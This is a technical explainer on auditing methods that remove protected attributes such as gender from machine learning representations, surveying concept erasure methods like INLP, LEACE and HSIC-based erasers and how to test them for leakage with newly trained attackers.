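# Auditing debiasing methods: whether the removal of bias from learned representations can be tested and explained

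## What it means to say that bias has been removed from a representation

Debiasing methods aim to remove protected information, such as a person's gender or race, from machine learning models or their data. Researchers have developed them for more than a decade, mainly with consequential decisions in mind, such as who gets a job interview or a loan. Many of these methods act on representations, also called embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that a model computes from its inputs and passes to later steps. Auditing a debiasing method means checking whether the protected information is gone from the representation and explaining what the method changed.

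For example, an employer might receive 1,000 job applications and use a language model to turn each résumé into a representation of 512 numbers. Each number need not stand for a recognizable attribute such as years of experience, but similar résumés get similar lists of numbers. A second, smaller model computes a score from these numbers without receiving the résumé itself, and the employer invites the applicants with the highest scores. If the 512 numbers contained no information about gender, the scores could not depend on gender, and neither could those of any other model the employer later built on the same numbers alone.

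### Why deleting the gender column does not delete gender

Deleting the gender column from the data, or the name from a résumé, does not stop others from inferring a person's gender or background. *Beyond the Name* (2026) notes that public-sector recruiters routinely delete such details on the premise that it does. The remaining data can still contain proxies, which are features that correlate with a protected attribute and so reveal it. A proxy can be a single feature, such as a first name, or a combination, such as a browsing history (*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, 2025).

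Amazon ran into this problem with an experimental recruiting tool. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report, describes how the company trained the tool on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. The tool marked down graduates of two all-women's colleges and résumés containing the word "women's", as in the captain of a women's chess club. Amazon made the tool neutral to those terms, but Dastin's sources said this did not guarantee that it wouldn't sort candidates in other discriminatory ways. The tool also favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés. Amazon eventually disbanded the team working on the tool.

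Many features that are each weakly correlated with gender can together predict it well. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, uses the example of visits to the website Pinterest, which in the United States had a small correlation with being female. One such feature is nearly useless for guessing gender, but a browsing history contains many. The usual measure of how well a classifier predicts is the AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing. If a classifier gives two women scores of 0.9 and 0.4 and two men scores of 0.6 and 0.2, the woman has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. If features are independent and normally distributed, and the average of each differs between men and women by a fifth of a standard deviation, one feature alone gives an AUROC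 of about 0.56, while a hundred together give about 0.92.

Much the same happens with real data. *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (2020) compared standard algorithms with and without the gender column of the Adult data set, a widely used collection of income records. Deleting the column barely changed accuracy or the disparity in favourable predictions between women and men. *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening* (2021) reports that after names, gendered words and hobbies were removed from résumés, a simple word-count model still separated men from women with an AUROC of 0.75, and a language model reached 0.82.

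Some proxies for gender look neutral. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had language models write German résumés from 30 real job-matching profiles, pairing every profile with 40 names so that the men and women had identical qualifications. They then deleted the names and neutralised gendered job titles. A classifier using word frequencies could still predict the gender of the deleted name, with an AUROC of 0.900 for ChatGPT's résumés and 0.915 for Gemini's. The most reliable clue was *Fachkraft*, a formally gender-neutral word for a specialist that few people would include in a list of gendered words. It was associated with female names.

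In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) measured how such clues add up. They generated nameless résumés for jobs in Singapore, varied how many kinds of personal detail each contained, and had the model Gemini 3 Flash guess the applicant's gender. Its F1 score, a measure of classification quality that equals 1 when every guess is right, was 0.472 with no personal details and 0.474 with languages only. Adding activities raised it to 0.774, then volunteering to 0.861 and hobbies to 0.980. The details were deliberate stereotypes, such as baking for women and martial arts fandom for men, so the figures show how clues combine, not how easily gender can be guessed from an average résumé.

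### Where a debiasing step can act

A debiasing step is any change to data, training or representations that aims to remove protected information or its influence. For data, the survey *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2023) lists rules that delete or replace gendered words, and procedures that repeatedly drop the feature that best predicts gender. Labels can also be changed. *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues, 2022) describes massaging, a method that changes some rejections in the disadvantaged group to acceptances, and some acceptances in the other group to rejections, before training.

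During training, developers can penalize unequal outcomes or add a training adversary, a classifier trained to predict gender from the representation while the rest of the model adjusts to make it fail. After training, they can apply an eraser, a fixed transformation of the finished representations. One simple eraser removes the direction along which the representations of men's and women's résumés differ most.

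Finally, an employer can correct only the outputs, for instance by setting a lower cut-off score for women, although a 1991 amendment to US employment law prohibits different cut-offs by sex or race in employment tests. This correction doesn't change the representation, so it cannot support any claim that gender has been removed from the 512 numbers.

### Three claims that share one name

A vendor that sells gender-free representations could be promising any of three things.

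The *recovery claim* is that no classifier of a specified kind can recover the protected attribute from the representation. Linear guardedness, for example, rules out recovery only by linear predictors, which use a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation. A more flexible classifier might still recover the attribute.

The *downstream claim* is that no model later trained on the representation can treat the groups differently by more than a stated amount. The vendor might promise that invitation rates for men and women will never differ by more than five percentage points, whoever builds the scoring model. A certificate is a proven bound of this kind that holds with a stated probability.

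The *decision claim* is that the decisions actually made are fair by some stated measure. It covers one scoring model, one cut-off and one pool of applicants.

### Measuring what remains

To check the recovery claim, an auditor trains classifiers on the representation. A probe is a small classifier trained on representations to test what they encode, an idea that *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) credits to Alain and Bengio (2016). A linear probe for the hiring example has 513 adjustable weights, one for each of the 512 numbers in the representation plus a constant. An attacker is a classifier trained after the removal, independently of the debiasing step, to recover the protected attribute. It can be as small as a probe or much larger.

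Suppose an attacker guesses the gender of 100 women and 100 men, and is right about 70 of the women and 60 of the men. Its balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates in the two groups, (0.70 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.65. Plain accuracy is misleading when one group is larger. If nine in ten applicants are men, guessing "man" every time is right 90% of the time but has a balanced accuracy of 0.5. Leakage is the attacker's balanced accuracy minus the 0.5 expected from chance, here 0.65 − 0.50 = 0.15.

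Mutual information describes the same dependence without reference to any particular attacker. Writing *Z* for the representation and *S* for the protected attribute, it is

I(Z;S) = Σ p(z,s) log₂ [ p(z,s) / (p(z) p(s)) ],

with an integral in place of the sum where the numbers are continuous. It equals zero exactly when the two are independent. Say that half the applicants are women, and that the representation is a single yes-or-no value that comes out as "yes" for 75% of women and 25% of men. The mutual information is then about 0.19 bits, out of the 1 bit that would settle the question. With 512 continuous numbers and a limited sample, nobody can calculate it directly. Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024), in *10 Years of Fair Representations*, therefore used the performance of trained classifiers as a stand-in.

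The demographic parity gap is a property of decisions. It is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable predictions. If the employer invites 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, the gap is 0.10. For more than two groups, *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* (Pouget, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) uses the largest difference between any two.

*Provably Fair Representations* (McNamara, Ong and Williamson, 2017) showed that leakage and the parity gap are closely connected. Any invitation rule can be used to guess gender by counting every invitation as "man" and every rejection as "woman". In the example just given, that guess is right for 30% of the men and 80% of the women, so its balanced accuracy is 0.55, and 2 × 0.55 − 1 = 0.10, which is the parity gap. The same arithmetic applies to every rule, so if the best possible attacker has balanced accuracy *b*,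 no decision made from the representation alone can have a parity gap above 2*b* − 1. With *b* = 0.65, the ceiling is 0.30.

An auditor, however, can test only with the attackers they have trained. If one of these attackers reaches 0.65 on the applicant population, a gap of 0.30 is possible, but a stronger attacker might reveal a larger one. A failed attack therefore supports a recovery claim but does not by itself establish a downstream claim. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) pointed out early on that downstream users with more powerful models than the ones used for debiasing may recover the attribute, which is a problem for a regulator who has to certify the data.

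### Fair decisions from a representation that still encodes gender

The decision claim can hold while the recovery claim fails. Suppose the employer's model gives men higher scores on average. It could even out the invitations by adding a little to every woman's score, but only if its representation distinguishes women from men.

Lohaus and colleagues found this pattern in image classifiers. They trained networks on photographs of celebrities to predict attributes such as smiling, with a penalty on the parity gap set at twelve different strengths. They then measured how well a linear classifier could recover a protected attribute from each network's last layer. In 71 of 72 pairings of task and protected attribute, recovery tended to improve as the penalty grew. In one of these pairings, the accuracy for gender reached 98%. The networks were trained to equalise outcomes, not to hide gender,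 so the method did not fail at its aim, but the result shows that equal outcomes are not evidence that information about a protected attribute has been removed.

Methods designed to remove the attribute can also leave it recoverable from the representation, even when the model's decisions differ little between groups. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) used a training adversary on a model that detects edema, a build-up of fluid, in chest X-rays. Probes still recovered the patient's sex with an AUROC of 0.950. The demographic parity gap was only 0.069, and the equalized odds gap, which compares the groups' true and false positive rates, was 0.033. An auditor who looked only at the decisions would have had little reason to suspect that the removal had failed.

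Cerrato and colleagues offer an explanation for such cases. Where the protected attribute correlates with the outcome, a weak classifier makes fairly even decisions across groups because it predicts poorly. If so, the evenness comes from the classifier's weakness and may disappear when someone trains a better one on the same representation.

Success on the recovery claim does not guarantee fair decisions. Parikh and colleagues took Dutch census data and dropped half the positive cases from the group that had fewer of them. Their removal method then cut the AUROC for the protected attribute from 0.77 to 0.52 and the demographic parity gap from 0.30 to 0.01, but the equalized odds gap rose from 0.05 to 0.31. Whether the decisions became fairer depends on which gap is used to measure fairness, so a decision claim means little unless it names its measure. Leininger and colleagues also caution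 that recoverable gender is a precondition for biased screening, not direct evidence that an employer discriminates.

### Who debiases, who builds and who checks

McNamara and colleagues divide the work among a data producer, a data user and a data regulator, which in their loan example are a credit bureau, a bank and a government authority. In the hiring example, the producer is the vendor that computes and debiases the representations, the user is the employer that trains a scoring model on them, and the auditor checks the vendor's claim. The vendor needs the gender labels and the employer needs the record of who got hired, but neither needs both.

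The division can also exist within one company. Pouget and colleagues describe a firm whose leadership sets the fairness criteria, whose data team prepares a debiased representation, and whose engineering, sales and marketing teams build on it. This arrangement is attractive because one check of the representation replaces a separate audit of every team's model. That benefit depends on the downstream claim, because a decision claim about the sales team's model does not cover a model that marketing builds later.

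Incentives are another reason to keep the roles separate. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (2018) considers a data owner who must choose a representation that keeps outside prediction vendors fair. McNamara and colleagues point to the opposite risk, that a user deliberately picks a weak learning method because it makes the representation look fair. Cerrato and colleagues have the trusted regulator both do the debiasing and measure what remains, which keeps gender labels from the user but means the regulator evaluates its own debiasing.

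### What an audit has to deliver

An audit must start with a claim precise enough to be false. "Our representations are gender-neutral" is too vague, but "No logistic regression trained on 10,000 labelled applicants reaches an AUROC above 0.55 on new applicants from the same pool" is precise enough because it specifies the attacker, the data, the measure and the tolerance. The claim must specify the pool because, as Parikh and colleagues point out, how well a classifier can recover the attribute depends on the evaluation data as well as the model.

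A claim that bias has been removed also needs a test that could refute it. The debiasing method SFID is based on the assumption that bias sits mostly in a limited set of a representation's numbers. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) tested this by replacing 100 of the 512 numbers in representations of face photographs, as SFID prescribes, and training logistic regression probes for race, gender and age before and after. Accuracy fell by less than 1%. It would have dropped sharply if the assumption were right, so this test could refute the claim. Measures of a model's output cannot test in this way whether bias is recoverable. *Association Restoration Test* (2026) explains that, for models trained to drop a misleading association, such measures show current behaviour but cannot settle whether the association is gone or is hidden and still usable.

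Finally, an audit should explain what changed in terms that readers can check. Leininger and colleagues chose a simple word-frequency classifier for this reason. It let them identify *Fachkraft* as the clue, whereas a more complex attacker might have returned only a score. The explanation must also cover any useful information that was lost, since a proxy can carry information that the employer is entitled to use. Tan and colleagues give the example of membership in a robotics club, which in their résumés indicated a male applicant and might also indicate technical interest. A debiasing step that suppresses the first signal may also remove the second, and the leakage score would be the same whether or not it did.

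## Removal methods and what each one guarantees

An auditor can test any debiased representation for leakage, and some removal methods also come with a proof about what attackers can recover. These proofs differ in which attackers they cover and whether they hold beyond the data used to fit the method.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training removes the attribute while the network learns its task. Cerrato and colleagues write the objective as a weighted sum, (1 − γ)·L_task + γ·L_fair, where γ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms. In the hiring example, L_task measures errors in predicting whom the employer hired, and L_fair, which the training adversary supplies, measures how much the representation reveals about gender.

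In each training step, the adversary updates its weights on a batch of applicants, and then the rest of the network updates its own. A common implementation uses a gradient-reversal layer, which passes the representation to the adversary unchanged and flips the sign of the gradient that comes back.

If the adversary were the best possible classifier at every training step, a representation from which it could predict gender no better than chance would contain no information about gender. A real adversary is a network of limited size, with limited time to adapt as the representation changes. When its accuracy ends at chance, gender may be gone, or it may remain in a form that this adversary has not learned to detect. The training record looks the same in both cases. Elazar and Goldberg showed in 2018 that newly trained classifiers can still recover the attribute from such representations.

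A vendor that relies on this method can therefore claim only that its own adversary predicted gender no better than chance at the end of training, not that any other attacker would do as poorly.

### Iterative nullspace projection

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), introduced in 2020, erases information in rounds. It trains a linear classifier to predict gender, then subtracts each representation's component along the classifier's weights, so that this classifier gives every representation the same score. It then trains a new classifier on what remains and repeats the process until new classifiers do no better than always guessing the larger group.

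One round of INLP is rarely enough, because the classifier's direction usually differs from the direction in which the group averages differ. Suppose a representation has two numbers, each with variance 1 and with a correlation of 0.5 between them. Women average 1 higher than men on the first number and the same on the second. The best-fitting linear classifier gives the first number a weight of 1 and the second a weight of −0.5, because subtracting part of the second cancels some of the variation in the first that is unrelated to gender. After INLP removes this direction, the group averages still differ by 0.2 on the first number and 0.4 on the second. A second round removes that difference, but it also removes all the remaining information, because the representation has only two dimensions.

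In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) counted how many dimensions each method deleted from the representations of BERT, a language model, which have 768 dimensions. They removed part of speech, which had 18 categories such as noun and verb. After 20 rounds, INLP had deleted 360 dimensions, and a linear classifier could still predict part of speech better than by always guessing the most common category. Their own method deleted 17 dimensions. They also report that running INLP on several layers of a language model at once reduces its output to gibberish.

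INLP decides when to stop by testing the classifiers it has trained, so it supports only claims about those classifiers, such as "After 20 rounds, a newly trained linear classifier did no better than guessing the larger group." The same is true of all linear predictors only if the groups' average representations have become equal, which INLP does not check.

### LEACE

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, equalises the group averages directly. In the notation of He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, it replaces each representation *E* with

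r(E) = E − Σ^{1/2} P Σ^{+1/2} (E − μ).

Here *E* is one applicant's list of 512 numbers and μ is the average list over all applicants. Σ is the covariance matrix, a 512 × 512 table of how each pair of numbers varies together. Σ^{1/2} is its square root, the matrix that gives Σ when multiplied by itself. Σ^{+1/2} is the pseudoinverse of that root, which equals the ordinary inverse when one exists. *P* is a projection that keeps only the direction Σ^{+1/2}Σ_{ES}, where Σ_{ES} lists the covariance of each of the 512 numbers with gender.

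The formula works from right to left. Subtracting μ centres the data. Multiplying by Σ^{+1/2} whitens them, so that all directions have equal variance and are uncorrelated. *P* picks out the component along the direction that varies with gender, Σ^{1/2} returns that component to the original scale, and the formula subtracts it from *E*.

In the two-number example, LEACE keeps the second number and replaces the first with the value that a linear regression predicts from the second. Men and women then have equal averages on both numbers. The mean squared change is 0.75, compared with 1.00 for a simpler eraser that sets the first number to its overall average. Belrose and colleagues proved that LEACE always makes the smallest mean squared change to the representations of any transformation that multiplies by a matrix, adds a constant and equalises the group averages.

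Equal averages are equivalent to linear guardedness. A linear predictor's score is a weighted sum, so its average over a group depends only on the group's average representation. If men and women have the same average representation, they have the same average score. Suppose errors are measured with a convex loss, one whose curve bends upward, such as squared error or the loss that logistic regression minimises. By Jensen's inequality, the average loss in each group is at least as high as the loss at the group's average score. Giving everyone the common average score therefore cannot increase the expected loss. That is a constant guess, so no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess.

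Conversely, a constant guess can be optimal only if the averages are equal. If they differ, adding a small weight in the direction of the difference to the best constant guess lowers the loss.

LEACE estimates the averages and covariances from a sample, and the group averages are exactly equal only on that sample. A logistic regression fitted to the same data gives everyone the same score and has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. He and colleagues point out that this result holds by construction, so it is not evidence about new data. Among new applicants, the group averages will differ a little by chance, and perhaps a lot if the applicant pool has changed.

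The vendor's claim is then that, on the data used to fit the eraser, no linear predictor of gender has a lower expected convex loss than a constant guess. He and colleagues also propose a version that equalises the averages separately within each task label for cases where the attribute and the task are correlated.

Removing a concept can reduce accuracy on other tasks only slightly. Belrose and colleagues removed gender from BERT representations of the short biographies in Bias in Bios, a data set that records each person's gender and profession. A classifier's accuracy at predicting profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%.

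However, erasers with the same guarantee can do very different amounts of damage, so an auditor can't judge the damage from the guarantee alone. Belrose and colleagues removed part of speech from every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B and measured how well it still predicted text. Its loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, and to 3.24 with SAL, an earlier eraser that does not adjust for correlations between the numbers in a representation. Deleting the same number of random directions left the loss at 0.69.

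### An attribute that the averages do not reveal

Groups with equal averages can still differ in other ways. Suppose a representation consists of two numbers, *a* and *b*, each +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common. Suppose also that the product *ab* is +1 for every woman and −1 for every man.

| *a* | *b* | *ab* | Gender | *a* + *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | woman | 2 |
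| −1 | −1 | +1 | woman | −2 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | man | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | man | 0 |

Both numbers average zero for women and for men. Neither number covaries with gender, so *P* is zero and LEACE returns the data unchanged. A logistic regression fitted to these data gives everyone a probability of one half. Any other linear score also has an AUROC of 0.5, because each group is symmetric around zero. But an attacker can identify everyone's gender correctly by multiplying the two numbers.

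Every fitted linear probe is therefore at chance here, but a linear score with a well-chosen cut-off does better. The rule "woman if *a* + *b* is greater than 1" is right for half the women and all the men, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.75 and a leakage of 0.25. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns convex losses. The other half of the women score −2, and a convex loss penalises that error enough to cancel the gain on the first half.

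The difference affects decisions based on a cut-off. An employer that invited everyone with *a* + *b* above 1 would invite half the women and none of the men, a demographic parity gap of 0.5. Belrose and colleagues list statistical parity among the properties equivalent to linear guardedness, but this can only mean parity in average scores, not in cut-off decisions.

*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) gives an even starker example, a classifier that always assigns a probability of 50.1% to the correct gender. Its loss is almost the same as that of guessing, but it is right every time. The paper therefore defines a second kind of guardedness in terms of accuracy. Under this definition, the limit that leakage places on the parity gap also applies to binary linear decisions. If the groups are equally large and linear leakage is at most ε, the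 gap is at most 2ε. In the earlier example, ε is 0.25 and the gap is 0.5, exactly at this limit.

### Downstream models with more than two classes

A log-linear model computes one linear score per class and turns the scores into probabilities. Logistic regression is the two-class case. A representation is log-linearly guarded if no such model predicts the attribute with a lower loss than guessing from the groups' proportions. Ravfogel and colleagues asked whether the predictions of a log-linear model trained on such a representation for another task can still reveal the attribute.

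In two-class tasks, if the representation is guarded to within ε, the predictions provably reveal less than ε about a two-valued attribute. The proof uses a simplified family of models that can output only two probabilities, such as 0.9 and 0.1. An attacker who infers gender from an invite-or-reject decision is then equivalent to a single two-class model applied to the representation, and guardedness already limits what such a model can infer. Guardedness against this family is a stronger condition than equal averages. The data with *a* and *b* do not satisfy it, because within this family the rule *a* + *b* > 1 beats a constant guess.

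The limit fails with four classes. Suppose an employer's model sorts applicants into four job families with the scores *a* + *b*, −*a* + *b*, −*a* − *b* and *a* − *b*. Which score is highest shows the signs of both *a* and *b*. Everyone in the first and third families is a woman, and everyone in the other two is a man. Each score is linear, but choosing the highest of the four is not, and that choice is enough to recover an applicant's gender.

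Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether classifiers' predictions still reveal gender after erasure. They used the biographies and an eraser called RLACE, which optimises a projection against a linear adversary. Ordinary two-class profession classifiers, trained on 15 pairs of professions, revealed little about gender. The researchers then trained classifiers with classes they chose adversarially, only to expose gender, and four to eight classes were enough to recover almost all of the gender information. An ordinary classifier of many professions may leak less, but the guarantee does not prevent it from leaking as much.

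A vendor of such representations can guarantee that no two-class linear model of the kind covered by the proof reveals more than ε about gender, but it cannot extend that guarantee to an employer that sorts applicants into several jobs.

### Erasers for nonlinear attackers

Belrose and colleagues conjecture that, without detailed knowledge of how the data were generated, no practical edit can prevent every nonlinear attacker from recovering the attribute while leaving the other information intact. In the worst case, a representation could contain the attribute in encrypted form, and finding it would be as hard as breaking the encryption. Recent nonlinear erasure methods are designed to reduce a general measure of statistical dependence between the representation and the attribute.

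*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) uses the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). HSIC is the average, over pairs of people, of the similarity of their representations multiplied by the similarity of their attributes, with both similarities centred. With a suitable similarity function, such as a Gaussian curve that falls with distance, the HSIC of a whole population is zero exactly when the representation and the attribute are independent.

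The example with *a* and *b* shows why this detects more than averages do. Suppose two people's attribute similarity is +1 if they have the same gender and −1 if not, and their representation similarity is 1 if both numbers match, 0.5 if one matches and 0.25 if neither does. Comparing one person with each of the four combinations gives 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.25, and dividing by four gives an HSIC of 0.0625, which is above zero, so the dependence is detected. With a linear similarity, which multiplies corresponding coordinates and adds the results, the sum is 2 − 0 − 0 − 2 = 0, so the dependence is missed.

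Obliviator alternates between two steps. First, it trains an encoder to lower the HSIC between its output and the protected attribute, while keeping a high HSIC with the original representation and, if available, the task labels. It then solves an eigenvalue problem to find functions of this output that follow the useful information closely but have no covariance with the attribute. These functions become the input to the next round.

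Obliviator searches only among smooth functions, because in a finite sample some sufficiently jagged function will always separate men from women by chance. The method therefore assumes that any real dependence is smooth, and it could miss an attribute that depends on the representation in a very irregular way.

Akbari and colleagues used ten classifiers to predict group membership from each representation and reported the highest accuracy. In their main comparisons on three data sets, Obliviator brought this accuracy close to the rate from always guessing the larger group, while the best competing method remained 8 to 14 percentage points above that rate.

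How much useful information is lost when an attribute is removed depends strongly on how the attribute and the task are related. One data set contained tweets labeled for sentiment and for race, with race inferred from dialect. When the two were unrelated, reducing the accuracy of race predictions to 55% lowered sentiment accuracy from 75.4% to 74.5%. When 80% of happy tweets but only 20% of sad ones were in African-American English, removal lowered sentiment accuracy from 72.4% to 57.8%.

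Akbari and colleagues also found a case where erasure only appeared to work. They trained a deeper encoder once, without the repeated second step. Neural-network attackers were at chance on its output, but a support vector machine, which classifies people by their similarity to training examples, reached about 80%. With fewer dimensions, the neural networks did about as well. The output still contained the information, but in a form that made those attackers hard to train.

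Akbari and colleagues acknowledge that a theoretical guarantee for optimal nonlinear erasure remains an open problem. Claims about nonlinear erasure are therefore empirical. For example, an audit might report that, on the sample tested, estimated dependence was near zero and the best of ten attackers had an accuracy close to that of always guessing the larger group.

### Erasure by reconstruction

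Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, also use HSIC to remove the attribute but preserve the remaining information differently. An encoder turns each representation into a code of 512 numbers, and a decoder is trained to reconstruct the representation from this code and the person's gender. Because the decoder is given the gender, the code only needs to contain the other information. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the HSIC between code and gender.

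The decoder can also change the attribute, which is known as steering. Given a woman's code and the label "man", it produces a corresponding male representation. Across three language models, a fixed classifier assigned at least 99.45% of such conversions to the new gender. When applied to toxicity, the same technique reduced the average toxicity score of text generated by the language model Qwen2.5-7B from 0.163 to 0.074, with a modest loss of fluency.

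The theory assumes that each representation is a one-to-one function of two independent components, the attribute and everything else. Simai and colleagues prove that if reconstruction is perfect and the code is independent of the attribute, the code keeps all the information in the second component. An auditor would still have to check the code's independence, because the theorem assumes it. Simai and colleagues state that training on finite data may achieve neither perfect reconstruction nor independence.

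The assumption that the ingredients are independent is also doubtful for résumés, since men's and women's work histories differ on average. In a simulation, Simai and colleagues gradually increased the overlap between the attribute and one of three other variables. Their attacker predicted the attribute only at chance throughout, but as the overlap grew, the code lost more of the overlapping variable while keeping the other two.

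Their main comparison with Obliviator uses the biographies. The table gives profession accuracy at roughly the same level of gender leakage. Obliviator has a range because it can run with or without profession labels. Always guessing "man" would give the correct gender 53.7% of the time.

| Language model | Accuracy for gender | Profession accuracy, Simai and colleagues | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
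|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | about 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek | about 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| LLaMA | about 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

Before erasure, profession accuracy with BERT was 80.5%. The newer method lowers it by about 6 points, and Obliviator lowers it by about 20 or more. The figures come from the best of five training runs for each method. In the LLaMA result, gender accuracy is still about 9 points above the guessing rate.

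Simai and colleagues also tested independence directly on tweets not used for training, with 20 separate samples at each size. With 1,000 tweets per sample, the test never rejected independence between the code and race. With 5,000, it rejected independence in 10 of 20 samples on one task and 13 of 20 on the other, compared with about one in 20 expected by chance. Some dependence had therefore survived, though too little to detect with 1,000 tweets.

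Their proof shows that if the code is independent of the attribute in the population, no attacker of any kind can recover the attribute from the code. Their own test suggests that this condition does not quite hold for the tweets.

### Whether a one-to-one network can remove anything

Cerrato and colleagues argue that many networks cannot remove protected information at all. Their theorem covers networks without randomness in which each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds a constant and applies a one-to-one function such as the sigmoid. Under the theorem, every layer of such a network has exactly as much mutual information with the protected attribute as the original data does.

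If a layer is one-to-one, its output determines its input, so the two have the same entropy, the amount of information needed to specify a value. For the same reason, the pair of output and attribute has the same entropy as the pair of input and attribute. The mutual information between the representation and the attribute depends only on these entropies and the attribute's own, so the layer cannot change it.

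The doubtful step is the claim that layers are one-to-one even when they have fewer outputs than inputs. A layer that adds two numbers maps both (3, 1) and (2, 2) to 4. Such collisions are unlikely in a finite data set if the weights are random, but trained weights are not random. In the earlier example, gender is still recoverable from the single output *a* + 0.5*b*, which takes four different values, but the single output *a* takes only two values and contains nothing about gender. Training with a penalty on leakage favors weights of the second kind. LEACE, which is also deterministic, maps different inputs to the same output by design.

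The first step of the proof, as written, also fails for continuous data, because a one-to-one change such as converting a length from metres to centimetres alters the entropy of a continuous variable. The conclusion still holds for layers that are one-to-one, because one-to-one changes do not affect mutual information. But a layer with fewer outputs than inputs cannot be one-to-one on continuous data that vary freely in every dimension.

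Cerrato and colleagues themselves discuss finite precision as an exception. In theory a sigmoid never reaches 1, but a computer using the common 32-bit format stores exactly 1 for any input above about 17, so those inputs become indistinguishable. They add that ReLU, a widely used function that turns negative numbers into zero, is not one-to-one either. Even then, if the data are discrete, the mutual information changes only in jumps, so gradient-based training has no slope to follow.

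For the same reason, the theorem does not apply to quantised encoders, which round their output or assign it to one of a limited number of codes. For example, the output *a* + 0.001*b* has four possible values, 1.001, 0.999, −0.999 and −1.001, which identify gender perfectly in exact arithmetic. Rounded to two decimals, they become 1.00 and −1.00, and gender can no longer be recovered. Rounding does not always remove gender, however. The output *a* + 0.5*b* reveals it just as well after rounding as before.

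Adding noise also makes the input harder to infer from the output. If the encoder adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to *a* + 0.001*b*, the best attacker is right only about 50.4% of the time. This protection depends on how many times an attacker can query the encoder. An attacker who could submit the same résumé 10,000 times, with fresh noise each time, could average the results and be right about 84% of the time.

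The theorem therefore holds for networks that are one-to-one. If the original data reveal gender, no test result can support the claim that such a network's representation is safe from every attacker. A given attacker may still fail, because a trained classifier has difficulty separating values as close as 1.001 and 0.999.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) reports that language models map different inputs to different representations, so the input is in principle recoverable. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) limits this to inputs that can actually occur. Attention, normalisation and the linear layers are not one-to-one over all possible numerical inputs, and a search over arbitrary inputs may end at one that does not resemble the original. Résumés meet the restriction because they are ordinary text. Where the result applies, the language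 model's own representation retains all the clues to gender in the résumé, and only a further step that is not one-to-one can remove any of them.

Simai and colleagues measured how well attackers can still detect toxicity when that further step is invertible. They used several published methods to convert the representations of toxic prompts into non-toxic ones, then trained new attackers to detect which prompts had been toxic. The attackers' accuracy was 86.8% on the original representations and 71.3% after MiMiC, a method that matches the averages and covariances of two groups. When the attackers first reversed MiMiC's transformation, their accuracy rose to 84.9%. Accuracy stayed at 77.1% when each representation was fully replaced by the decoder's output, a step that has no inverse.

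## Testing for leakage with newly trained attackers

Most removal methods have no proof that they work against every attacker on new data, so an auditor has to try to recover the protected attribute from the finished representation. Elazar and Goldberg (2018) described the basic test in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. After debiasing, they trained a new classifier on the representations alone, with no access to the original inputs or the encoder, and measured how well it predicted the attribute on unseen examples.

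### How to run the test

The vendor first freezes the debiasing step. Otherwise, the vendor could keep adjusting it until the auditor's attackers failed. Those attackers would then in effect be training adversaries, whose failure is weak evidence that the bias has been removed.

The auditor then keeps the data for fitting the eraser apart from the data for training the attackers. He and colleagues do this in five rounds. In each round, a different fifth of the people forms the test group, and the rest divide into a larger part A for the eraser and a smaller part B for the attackers. With 10,000 applicants, one round would look like this:

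| Group | Applicants | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| A, training | 5,760 | Fit the eraser and train models for the employer's task |
| A, validation | 640 | Choose among the models for the employer's task |
| B, training | 1,440 | Train the attackers |
| B, validation | 160 | Choose the best attacker |
| Test | 2,000 | Measure leakage and task accuracy |

If the vendor has already fitted its eraser, the auditor only needs a sample that excludes the people in the vendor's fitting data. Each person's records must also stay in the same group, or an attacker could recognise someone from the training group instead of inferring the attribute. He and colleagues split X-rays by patient for this reason.

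Without this separation, the result can make the vendor's debiasing look more effective than it is, because LEACE is designed so that a logistic regression trained on the data used to fit the eraser performs at chance.

The attackers must be trained on the debiased representations, because a classifier trained on the untreated ones relies on patterns that debiasing may only have moved. They should also come from several families, because one kind of classifier may find what another misses. Akbari et al. try various nonlinear attackers for this reason and report the highest accuracy. He et al. use logistic regression and a small neural network, which they train from three random starting points.

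The auditor uses the validation group to pick the best attacker and reports that attacker's result on the test group. Using the test group for both would exaggerate leakage. If ten attackers guessed independently and at random on 100 women and 100 men, their balanced accuracies would scatter around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.035, and the best of the ten would average about 0.55.

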